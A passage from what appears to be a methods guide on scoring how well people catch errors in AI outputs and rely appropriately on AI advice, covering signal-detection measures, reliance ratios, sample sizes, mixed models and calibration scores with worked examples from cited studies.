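The experts seldom changed their own scores in the second round, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. I don't think this is a failure to act, because an expert who has already scored a video should usually keep her score when she sees a wrong one from the AI. Only 17% of the revisions made next to planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the ground truth. A test of whether people act on their doubts would need a task in which the wrong output is used unless somebody changes it.

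### Equal performance with different criteria

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed viewing all human oversight of AI as signal detection, including the detection of unfair outputs. An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows what this approach can add to a comparison of interfaces.

The 290 British participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether some of the words shared a given theme. Each did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without. One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation from GPT-4, either by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and uncertainties but got no recommendation. GPT-4 was right 70% of the time.

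The groups differed significantly in criterion, but not in accuracy or d′. The criterion was 1.16 for people working alone. It was 0.19 lower for people given a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those given a recommendation and the exploring tool. For people given the tool without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. This group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

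A hit in this experiment is finding a theme that is there, not catching an AI error, so the lower criterion means that people with recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. If d′ were 1.5, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes that people find from 34% to 47%, and the share of false themes that they accept from 3% to 6%. In a search for suspects, Benk and Miller's example, that would double the number of innocent people accused.

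The data don't fully support two of their conclusions. They describe performance as identical, but a non-significant difference in a test with ten rounds per phase doesn't rule out a real one. In my example, accuracy would improve by about five points if half the themes were real. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people with more knowledge of the task had a higher d′ but their criterion did not differ. However, all the participants were lay people, and to show equal susceptibility they would have to compare how far the recommendation moved the criterion of more and less knowledgeable people, rather than their average criteria.

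### Finding, explaining and correcting the error

A flag shows only that a reader objected to something in the answer. If an answer wrongly says that Herschel discovered Neptune in 1781, a reader may flag it because she thinks the date is too early. Her flag is scored as a hit, but she has not detected the error, because she still believes that Herschel discovered Neptune. Testers can learn more by asking her to do more than flag the answer.

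| Level | What the reader does | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Says that something is wrong | "Wrong." |
| Location | Marks the faulty words | "Neptune" |
| Reason | Says what is wrong with them | "That was a different planet." |
| Correction | Supplies the right content | "Herschel discovered Uranus." |

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a similar scale for feedback on planted errors. A language model wrote three replies to each error: one that only said the answer was wrong, one that pointed out the problem, and one that also gave the fix.

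Scores for detecting, locating and correcting errors can differ widely. *ReFACT* (2025) scored language models separately on these three tasks, using false statements in scientific texts. The models were much better at locating negated statements than swapped terms, and correction was the hardest task. The best model, GPT-4o, got only 28% of the corrections right. The same separate scores would work for people, though the proportions may differ.

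*ReFACT* also reports that a common automatic measure of text similarity gave several models more than 0.85 out of 1 for corrections that were mostly wrong. A subtly wrong answer is already almost identical to the right one, so any such measure will give a high score to people who change nothing. Scorers therefore have to check whether the faulty claim is now true.

Chen and colleagues call a flag that names the actual fault a "right-reason hit". Using the rate of these hits in the formula for d′ would be a mistake, because it would exclude lucky hits but still count false alarms. A reader who flags 30% of everything at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so her d′ is 0. Without her lucky hits, she would seem to be worse than chance. I would calculate d′ from all flags and report the right-reason rate next to it.

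How testers ask for reasons can also affect which outputs people flag. If people must explain only the outputs they flag, flagging outputs takes more work than accepting them, and some people will accept doubtful outputs to finish sooner. Asking for a one-sentence reason for every output takes longer but removes that incentive. At least two scorers should then mark the reasons without knowing which group each participant was in.

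Some studies record only corrections. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one in which doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients and, on average, missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Correction is a sensible outcome to measure because it protects the patient, but an unchanged draft doesn't show whether the doctor overlooked the error or thought it harmless. Edits to correct drafts also need scoring, because people can replace a true statement with a false one.

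### How many people and how many errors

A test with only four wrong outputs gives a very rough estimate of how well one person detects errors. If she catches two, her hit rate is 50%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93%. Even if she catches all four, her true rate could be as low as 40%. Estimates become more precise only slowly as the test gets longer. Someone who catches 12 of 20 errors and wrongly flags 2 of 20 correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.5, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.5. Testers need well over a hundred items per person to rank individuals, but can use fewer if they only want to compare groups.

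Testing more people doesn't make up for using too few errors. Suppose 100 people judge the same four wrong outputs, and 25% catch the first error, 45% the second, 65% the third and 85% the fourth, for an average hit rate of 55%. A tester who treats the 400 verdicts as independent will report an interval from 50% to 60%, which is roughly right for these four errors. For a claim about errors of this kind in general, the sample size is four, and the interval runs from 14% to 96%. With 40 errors that varied as much, it would be about 47% to 63%.

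In the teaching-video study, experts' revisions depended heavily on the item. For correct AI scores, all the changes fell on about 15 of the 80 scores (19%). If 17% of all ratings changed, about nine in ten experts revised their rating on those 15 scores and nobody did on the other 65. A split this sharp is odd enough to be worth checking in the ratings that Dong and colleagues released.

An analysis therefore has to allow for both sources of variation. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains why: a result should hold for other participants and for other materials. The model that best keeps false positives under control has random effects for both, meaning that it estimates how far each person and each item departs from the average. For a mixed set it can take this form:

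z(chance of a flag) = −c + d′ × w + person + item

Here w is ½ for a wrong output and −½ for a correct one. The person term accounts for people who flag more or less readily than average, and a fuller model also lets d′ differ from person to person. The item term accounts for errors that are unusually easy to spot and correct outputs that look suspicious.

In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) recommend models of this type for lie detection research, where the liars vary as well as the judges. They argue that averaging each person's accuracy first can give misleading estimates and can confuse bias with sensitivity. Vuorre and Zloteanu's 2023 notebook contains code for fitting the models in R, a free statistics program. Because the models draw estimates towards the group average, they can also estimate d′ for people with perfect scores without the half-point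 correction.

The design determines which effects a tester can estimate. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) included a random effect for the scenario but not for the person, because each participant looked for errors in only one AI explanation of a moral judgment. Dong and colleagues calculated their confidence interval by resampling the 12 videos, which accounts for differences between videos but not for the chance that 12 other experts would have done better or worse. When they left out one video at a time, the area stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. Chen and colleagues ran the same check on their 19 tasks and found that no single task accounted for their result.

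The best remedy is to give each participant a random selection from a large pool of items. If 100 people each judge 10 wrong outputs, the tester gets 1,000 judgments whether they all see the same 10 or each see a random 10 from a pool of 100, but the tester learns far more about AI errors in general from the larger pool.

Testers can also estimate each item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct judgment rises with a person's ability. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tried this with a test of how people judge AI-made music. Participants answered only 34% of the questions correctly on average, and the estimated discrimination was close to zero (about 0.02), so the items barely distinguished better listeners from worse ones. The paper switched to mixed models.

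In a mixed set, a suspicious person does well on the wrong outputs and badly on the correct ones, so a model with a single ability for "being right" will again mix sensitivity with criterion. Testers should analyze the correct and wrong outputs separately.

### Long outputs with several errors

All these scores assume that a reader gives one verdict on each output, which is either right or wrong. But a report of several pages may contain 20 claims, three of them false. Suppose a reader catches 40% of false claims and objects to 2% of true ones, with each judgment independent of the others. Her d′ for single claims is 1.8. Her scores for whole reports are very different if she flags a report as soon as she objects to any claim in it.

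| Text of 20 claims | Chance that she flags it | d′ for whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 33% | – |
| One false claim | 59% | 0.7 |
| Three false claims | 85% | 1.5 |

The judge's d′ doubles when the texts contain more errors, although she is no better at spotting each one. Her criterion also falls from a strict 1.15 for single claims to −0.3 for texts with three errors, as if she were quick to suspect errors. Whole-text scores are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length with the same number of errors.

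Scoring each claim separately solves part of the problem, but it makes people read far more closely than they normally would, and the verdicts affect one another. A reader who has found one error may distrust the rest of the text, or may think the job is done and stop looking.

If people can mark any passage, the false-alarm rate has no clear meaning because there is no fixed number of correct passages to divide by. Testers can instead report the share of errors found and the number of mistaken marks per text or per thousand words. An omission has no words to mark, so the test needs a separate question about what is missing.

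## Scoring reliance on advice

To measure reliance rather than error detection, testers have people answer the question themselves with the AI output available, then check whether the output changed their answer.

### One answer or two

In the one-step protocol, people see the question and the AI output together and give one answer. In the two-step protocol, they first answer on their own, then see the AI output and give a final answer.

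Suppose a test asks which planet William Herschel discovered in 1781, and both the chatbot and the reader answer Neptune. In a one-step test, the tester can't know whether the chatbot misled the reader or whether she would have answered Neptune anyway. A two-step test also records her answer before she sees the chatbot's. If that first answer was Uranus, which is correct, the chatbot probably changed her mind. If it was Neptune, the chatbot only confirmed a mistake she had already made.

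With the one-step protocol, testers can still measure how accurate people's answers are and how often they match the AI's wrong outputs. They can also estimate the AI's influence on a group if other people answer the same questions without it. For example, if 40% of people answer correctly on their own and 70% do so after seeing a correct output, the output seems to have changed the answers of half of the 60% who would have been wrong. This estimate assumes that the output led nobody who would have been right to answer wrongly, and testers can't tell from it which people the output influenced.

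*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than how much they trusted the AI. Twenty used a protocol with two or more steps and four used the one-step protocol, so some used both.

### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the AI output and the final answer can each be correct or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The experiments in the review classify these combinations in three ways, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view (ten experiments), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two).

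| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
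| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

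The traditional view doesn't use the first answer, so it also works with the one-step protocol. But it counts the first row as over-reliance, even though the person was already wrong before she saw the AI output.

The appropriateness view counts only the four combinations in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Max Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, argued that the traditional measures can't distinguish between judging the AI's advice correctly and just happening to give the same answer as the AI.

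In the dominance view, the name for each combination has a noun for what the person did and an adjective for whether the final answer was correct. "Beneficial over-reliance" therefore means switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. According to the other two views, people should do this, so "over-reliance" can have opposite meanings in different studies.

The table works best for yes-or-no questions. With more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, and researchers have to decide whether to count those cases.

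### Two ratios

The appropriateness view leads to two scores:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the correct answer / all cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the correct answer / all cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. Someone who never follows it scores 0% and 100%. Someone who follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 60% and 40%. The two ratios add up to 100% for anyone who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, and to more than 100% for anyone who can.

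Other common measures don't separate these abilities. Eight of the experiments in the review report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer. Both figures rise when people follow more advice, whether it is correct or not.

### Twenty items, nine of which count

Suppose a person answers 20 true-or-false questions in a two-step test. She is right on 11 at first, and the AI is right on 12.

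| First answer | AI output | Items | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Correct | 5 | 3 |
| Correct | Wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The other 11 items don't count towards either ratio, because she and the AI agreed from the start.

On the traditional view, she over-relied on five of the AI's eight wrong outputs, or 62.5%. But she had already made four of those five mistakes on her own, so the AI led her from a correct answer to a wrong one only once.

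Nine items are far too few to measure one person's reliance precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for her relative AI reliance runs from 15% to 95%, and the interval for her relative self-reliance runs from 19% to 99%.

Testers can work out in advance how many items will count. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the expected numbers are:

for relative AI reliance: items × (1 − person's accuracy) × (1 − error share)

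for relative self-reliance: items × person's accuracy × error share

If a person is right 55% of the time and 40% of the AI outputs are wrong, a tester needs about 90 items to get at least 20 of each kind. If the person is right 90% of the time and 5% of the outputs are wrong, the tester needs about 440. People and AI systems often find the same questions hard, so they disagree less often than these formulas predict. It makes sense to choose questions that about half the pilot participants get right and make about half the outputs wrong.

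Testers who have a correct and a wrong output for every question can also wait for each person's first answer before choosing which output to show. They can show the wrong output to people who were right and the correct output to people who were wrong, so that every item contributes to the score. However, people would soon notice an AI that always contradicted them, so testers should do this for only some of the items.

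Different people's scores are also based on different items. A knowledgeable person's first answer is wrong only on the hardest questions, so her relative AI reliance depends entirely on those, while a beginner's also depends on easy questions. The ratios are therefore better for comparing randomly assigned groups than for comparing experts with novices. Even with random groups, any difference in treatment should begin after the first answer, because otherwise it could change which items count.

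Neither ratio measures the harm an AI can do by confirming a mistake. In the example, the AI gave the same wrong answer as the person on four questions, and she kept all four answers. She might have reconsidered some of them if she had answered twice without any AI. Testers can check this by including a group that does so.

### A trial with advice from a language model

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the two-step protocol to test three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. They recruited 400 people online in the United States and assigned about 100 to each of four groups. Everyone saw advice that GPT-4o had written in advance:

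- The first group saw the advice as it was, with an answer and an explanation.
- The second group also saw a disclaimer that asked them to verify the information.
- The third group saw the words that the model had been less certain of when it generated them highlighted in red or pink.
- The fourth group saw an explanation without the final answer, which they had to work out from it.

Each person answered two difficult multiple-choice questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw good or bad advice on each question. People earned a small bonus for each correct answer, both before and after seeing the advice.

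On the LSAT questions, people answered 36.0% correctly before seeing the advice and 46.1% afterwards. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

| LSAT questions | Advice alone | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Relative self-reliance | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
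| Correct advice followed / wrong advice followed | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| d′ (calculated) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Reluctance to follow, c (calculated) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The last two rows use the formulas for error detection, but here d′ measures how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, and a higher c means they followed less advice. Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice of both kinds. With the disclaimer, they seem to have become better at telling the two kinds apart.

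Bo and colleagues conclude that the disclaimer was the only intervention that improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Their evidence is in the third row of the table, where the difference between the disclaimer and the advice alone has a p-value of 0.04. This is weak evidence, because they made three such comparisons for this task alone and used only two LSAT questions. Judging from the accuracy figures, each group also had only about 50 cases in which the model was right and the person had been wrong. With so few cases, the rise in relative AI reliance from 66% to 71% could easily be due to chance.

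Their measure of relative self-reliance is also broader than the usual one. It includes cases in which the person and the model chose different wrong answers, and it counts keeping one's own wrong answer as a success because switching would not have helped. Since people got most LSAT questions wrong at first, such cases probably make up more than half of those used to calculate the ratio. This makes the ratio a weaker measure of whether people keep correct answers than it seems.

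For the bean jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 250, sees advice of 450 and settles on 400, their weight of advice is 0.75. Good advice here means an estimate that would bring the person closer to the true number, even if the estimate isn't very accurate.

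To calculate the ratios, the researchers needed a cut-off above which a change counted as following the advice. They tried three cut-offs, and the results for the group given only the advice show how much the choice matters.

| Weight of advice that counts as following | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Good advice followed / bad advice followed | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
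| More than 0.01 | 91% | 15% | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| More than 0.5 | 80% | 39% | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| More than 0.99 | 47% | 68% | 1.45 | 0.39 |

All three rows describe the same people giving the same estimates. The fourth column rises as the definition of following advice gets stricter, so a group can also score higher on this measure just by following less advice. The two ratios should therefore always appear next to this measure.

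None of the interventions improved this measure for the bean jars. Leaving out the final answer had the largest effect. With the lowest cut-off, relative self-reliance rose from 15% to 43%, but relative AI reliance fell from 91% to 67%. People in this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some may have decided finishing the model's calculation wasn't worth the effort.

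Both tasks had a single correct answer, and people couldn't ask the model anything or look things up. With a summary or an essay, testers would first have to define what counts as following the AI, such as handing in text that contains a planted false claim.

### Ten datasets reanalysed

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of results on switching, from a reanalysis of ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

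The AI systems were right in 77% of cases and disagreed with people in about a third. On average, people were more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. When the AI was right and the person had been wrong, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people kept their own answer in 80% of cases.

Berger and colleagues estimated for each dataset how well people told correct advice from wrong advice (d′) and how inclined they were to reject advice in general (c). Both values, which they plot but do not list, differed widely between datasets. The overall rates of 34% and 80% correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people discriminated poorly and were reluctant to follow advice.

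This reluctance made people less accurate. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, but people ended up with the correct answer in only about 52%, so they would have done better by always following its advice. With a d′ of 0.43, the best they could have done was about 63%, by following 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice. Following advice that often would have made their review close to a formality. People who discriminate this poorly can add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy by reviewing its answers.

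These results may not carry over to chatbots, because nearly all the systems were predictive, meaning they assigned a label or a probability to an image, a video, a text or an offender's profile. The only generative system was ChatGPT 3.5, which people used to check 40 news headlines. As in the original study, the researchers counted its "unsure" responses as wrong, and these made up at least 13 of its 19 "wrong" outputs. It is much easier for people to keep a correct answer when a chatbot gives an "unsure" response than when it confidently contradicts them.

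The researchers also couldn't always observe people switching. In four datasets, different people answered with and without the AI, so the researchers estimated switching by comparing the two groups. In the two colonoscopy datasets, the same doctors judged the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart. Some of them would probably have changed a few diagnoses in that time without any advice, and the researchers counted those changes as responses to the AI.

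### How much reliance is right

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance isn't based on a statistical standard. The definition depends on whether the AI was right, which people don't know when they decide. Suppose someone knows that an AI is right 90% of the time and has no idea of the answer herself. She should follow it every time, but the usual definition would count one in ten of those decisions as over-reliance.

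The definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with an AI's help are less accurate than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong outputs, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, then chooses between the two. People over-rely if they side with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they do so in a smaller share. The loss in accuracy is divided into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

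The 20-item example shows how the calculation works.

| Strategy | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI, which beats always keeping one's own answer (11) | 12 |
| Choosing correctly in all nine disagreements | 16 |
| Following the AI in four disagreements, in the best possible cases | 15 |
| What the person did, which was to follow the AI in four disagreements | 13 |

If she had chosen well between the two answers, she could have got four more right than by always following the AI. She got one more. She missed one of the other three because she followed the AI in four disagreements instead of five, and two because she followed it in the wrong ones. Her reliance loss is therefore 25% of the possible gain, and her discrimination loss is 50%.

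This separation changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment with LSAT questions, in which overreliance on the AI was the suspected reason that explanations failed to help. In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would have helped little, but showing them which kinds of question it tends to get wrong might have helped.

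In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%. Even the rational decision-maker would have gained little from people's own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to showing whether people and an AI can do better together than either alone.

Researchers who use the two ratios could reply that the objection applies mainly to a single over-reliance rate. The person who sensibly follows an AI that is right 90% of the time has a relative AI reliance of 100% and, if her own answer is ever right when the AI's is wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0%. Together, these figures correctly show that she always follows the AI and doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, without implying that she was foolish to do so.

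They could add that the ratios require no assumptions about what a rational person could have known. In the example, the benchmark of 16 depends on somebody being able to tell who was right in every disagreement, which may be impossible. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound, and also estimate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. With long texts, where every case is different, the gap between the two bounds could be large.

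This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A relative self-reliance of 75% may be good or bad, depending on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful its errors are, and the ratios can't show which. Testers can fill much of this gap by reporting the accuracy of people's final answers alongside the accuracy they would have had by always following the AI or by always keeping their own answers.

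### Whether the first answer changes the final one

The two-step protocol may affect how much people rely on the AI. Someone who has already answered a question is better prepared to judge the AI's answer, but she may also be reluctant to change her own. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first can make people think harder even without any other intervention. They chose the protocol partly for this reason, because they expected people who had not engaged with a question to rely too much on the advice.

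An experiment on predicting rearrests compared the two protocols. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the offender's profile, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people who predicted first came closer to the right amount of reliance. However, these people also had a slightly higher discrimination loss, so predicting first did not seem to help them recognise when the AI was right.

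The ten datasets offer slight evidence that people are less likely to accept AI advice once they have committed to an answer. Berger and colleagues propose an alternative to AI advice in which a second person, who sees neither earlier answer, decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right, these second people chose its answer in 71% of disagreements, whereas people who had already answered switched to it in 34%. But reluctance to switch can't explain the whole gap, because the people who could have switched had all got the question wrong, while many of the second people would have got it right anyway.

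Bonuses can also affect the final answer. Bo and colleagues paid for a correct answer at either step, so people who were unsure could give two different answers to improve their chances of earning a bonus. Some people may therefore have switched for that reason rather than because the advice convinced them.

Bo and colleagues expect that, as chatbots become more common, many users will consult them without trying the question first. To predict how these users will behave, testers can give a second group the same items in one step, without asking for an initial answer. If 55% of the one-step group's final answers to items with wrong outputs match the AI's, compared with 40% in the two-step group, the two-step test understates how much people would rely on the AI in ordinary use.

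## Scoring trust and confidence against accuracy

Two people can follow the same AI advice even when one is nearly certain it is right and the other suspects it may be wrong. Testers can measure this difference by asking people how sure they are of the AI system in general or of each output.

### Trust in the system and confidence in an answer

Trust questionnaires typically have people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this chatbot", often on a scale from 1 to 7. Irons and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more when given an explanation (5.4) than when given the full article (4.1), but these ratings don't show which group's trust was closer to the right level, because a rating of 5.4 doesn't correspond to any rate of accuracy.

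Testers can check a person's probability ratings against the share of answers that are correct. If she gives each of 20 answers a 90% chance of being correct, about 18 should be correct. Testers can also check her guess of how many answers in the whole set are correct, but that single number doesn't show which answers she doubted.

Questionnaires can still measure what the ground truth doesn't cover, such as whether people would use the system again and whether they distrust its accuracy, its handling of private data or the company behind it.

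Self-reports are weaker evidence of how well people catch errors. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about their use of AI. Students who had repeatedly come across made-up court cases rated how often they check AI citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. Finding made-up cases may have made students more careful, but careful students also find more of them. The students were a convenience sample, and they didn't judge any outputs, so the survey didn't measure how well they check.

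The researchers gave three AI tools 60 contract-law cases with known answers and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 cases wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on all 19. If the students had judged the tools' answers, the study would have included a mix of correct and wrong answers.

### Scoring ten probabilities

Suppose the reader of the ten astronomy answers now says how likely each one is to be correct, using only three levels.

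| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1, 6, 7 and 10 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 70% | 4, 5 and 8 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 20% | 2, 3 and 9 | 1 of 3 | 33% |

A calibration curve plots the share of answers that were correct against the stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated person, all the points lie on the diagonal. This reader's point for 90% lies below the diagonal, so she was overconfident about those answers. Her point for 20% lies above it, so she was too doubtful about those.

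Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each level weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.67| + 0.3 × |0.20 − 0.33| = 0.11

Her stated probabilities were therefore 11 percentage points off on average. When people use the whole scale, testers first sort the answers into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%.

ECE is unreliable for one person because chance alone moves points off the diagonal of the calibration plot. A perfectly calibrated person who judges 40 answers, eight in each of five bins, will have an ECE above 0.1 on average. Pooling many people's judgments avoids most of this problem, but one person's overconfidence can then cancel out another's underconfidence.

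The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Saying 90% adds 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The reader's score is:

Brier score = (0.84 + 0.67 + 0.72) / 10 = 0.223

The three numbers in brackets are the totals for the answers she rated at 90%, 70% and 20%. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

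### Calibrated but unable to tell answers apart

A second reader might give every answer a 60% chance of being correct. Six of the ten answers are correct, so she is perfectly calibrated, even though she cannot tell which ones are wrong.

| | First reader | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.50 |

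The area under the ROC curve here uses the stated probabilities as ratings. The first reader's Brier score is better despite her worse calibration, because the score combines both abilities:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration penalty − discrimination credit

0.223 = 0.240 + 0.015 − 0.032

The uncertainty depends only on the set (0.6 × 0.4). The calibration penalty is like ECE but squares the distances. The discrimination credit measures how far the share correct at each level (75%, 67% and 33%) is from the overall 60%. Both the penalty and the credit are zero for the second reader.

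The Brier score is also a better basis for a bonus than ECE. Someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct gets the best expected score by saying 70%. A bonus for a low ECE would reward anyone who guessed the share of correct answers and gave that probability every time.

People sometimes know how accurate they are overall without knowing which of their answers are wrong. In a trivia task in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people predicted their own overall score well, but their confidence in individual answers was essentially random. However, they were judging their own answers, not an AI's.

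Even with perfect calibration, poor discrimination means that avoiding errors requires rejecting many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated language model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. A person with equally poor discrimination would face the same trade-off when deciding which answers to use.

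### What models know and what people think they know

The main study of people's confidence in individual AI answers is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned internally to possible responses. The participants didn't see these numbers.

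In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

| Model | Answers correct | Area under the ROC curve, model's confidence | Area under the ROC curve, people's confidence |
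|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The difference between the last two columns is the discrimination gap. The areas correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and only 0.3 to 0.4 for people. (The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. Taken literally, it would give an area of 0 to someone who always says 60%, so anyone who reuses it should count ties as half.)

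The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's own. For GPT-3.5, people's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.29, much higher than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being overconfident. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than others, and not measurably better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

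The choice of questions probably helped the models. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which makes it easier to separate correct answers from wrong ones using that confidence. They didn't pick questions to vary the cues that people use. The models are also several generations old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller now.

### Longer explanations and words of doubt

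In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each version came in three lengths: a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), and just the confidence phrase and the answer (about 9 words). Another 179 people judged these.

People were clearly less confident when the model expressed doubt, and they were more confident when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it doesn't. But the extra words didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

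Both figures are slightly lower than in the first experiment. One likely reason is that the researchers assigned expressions of doubt without regard to the model's actual confidence, so people who took "I am not sure" seriously were relying on an uninformative cue.

The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the judgments of answers that were worded with doubt when confidence was low and with certainty when it was high. Both gaps narrowed. But this was a simulation with existing data, and nobody used a chatbot that consistently worded its answers this way. People who did might learn to take expressions of doubt more seriously.

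In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves. When the wording matched the model's confidence, their confidence was better informed, but their answers were no more accurate, since people who know that an answer is doubtful still have to find a better one. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

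### A bet on every answer

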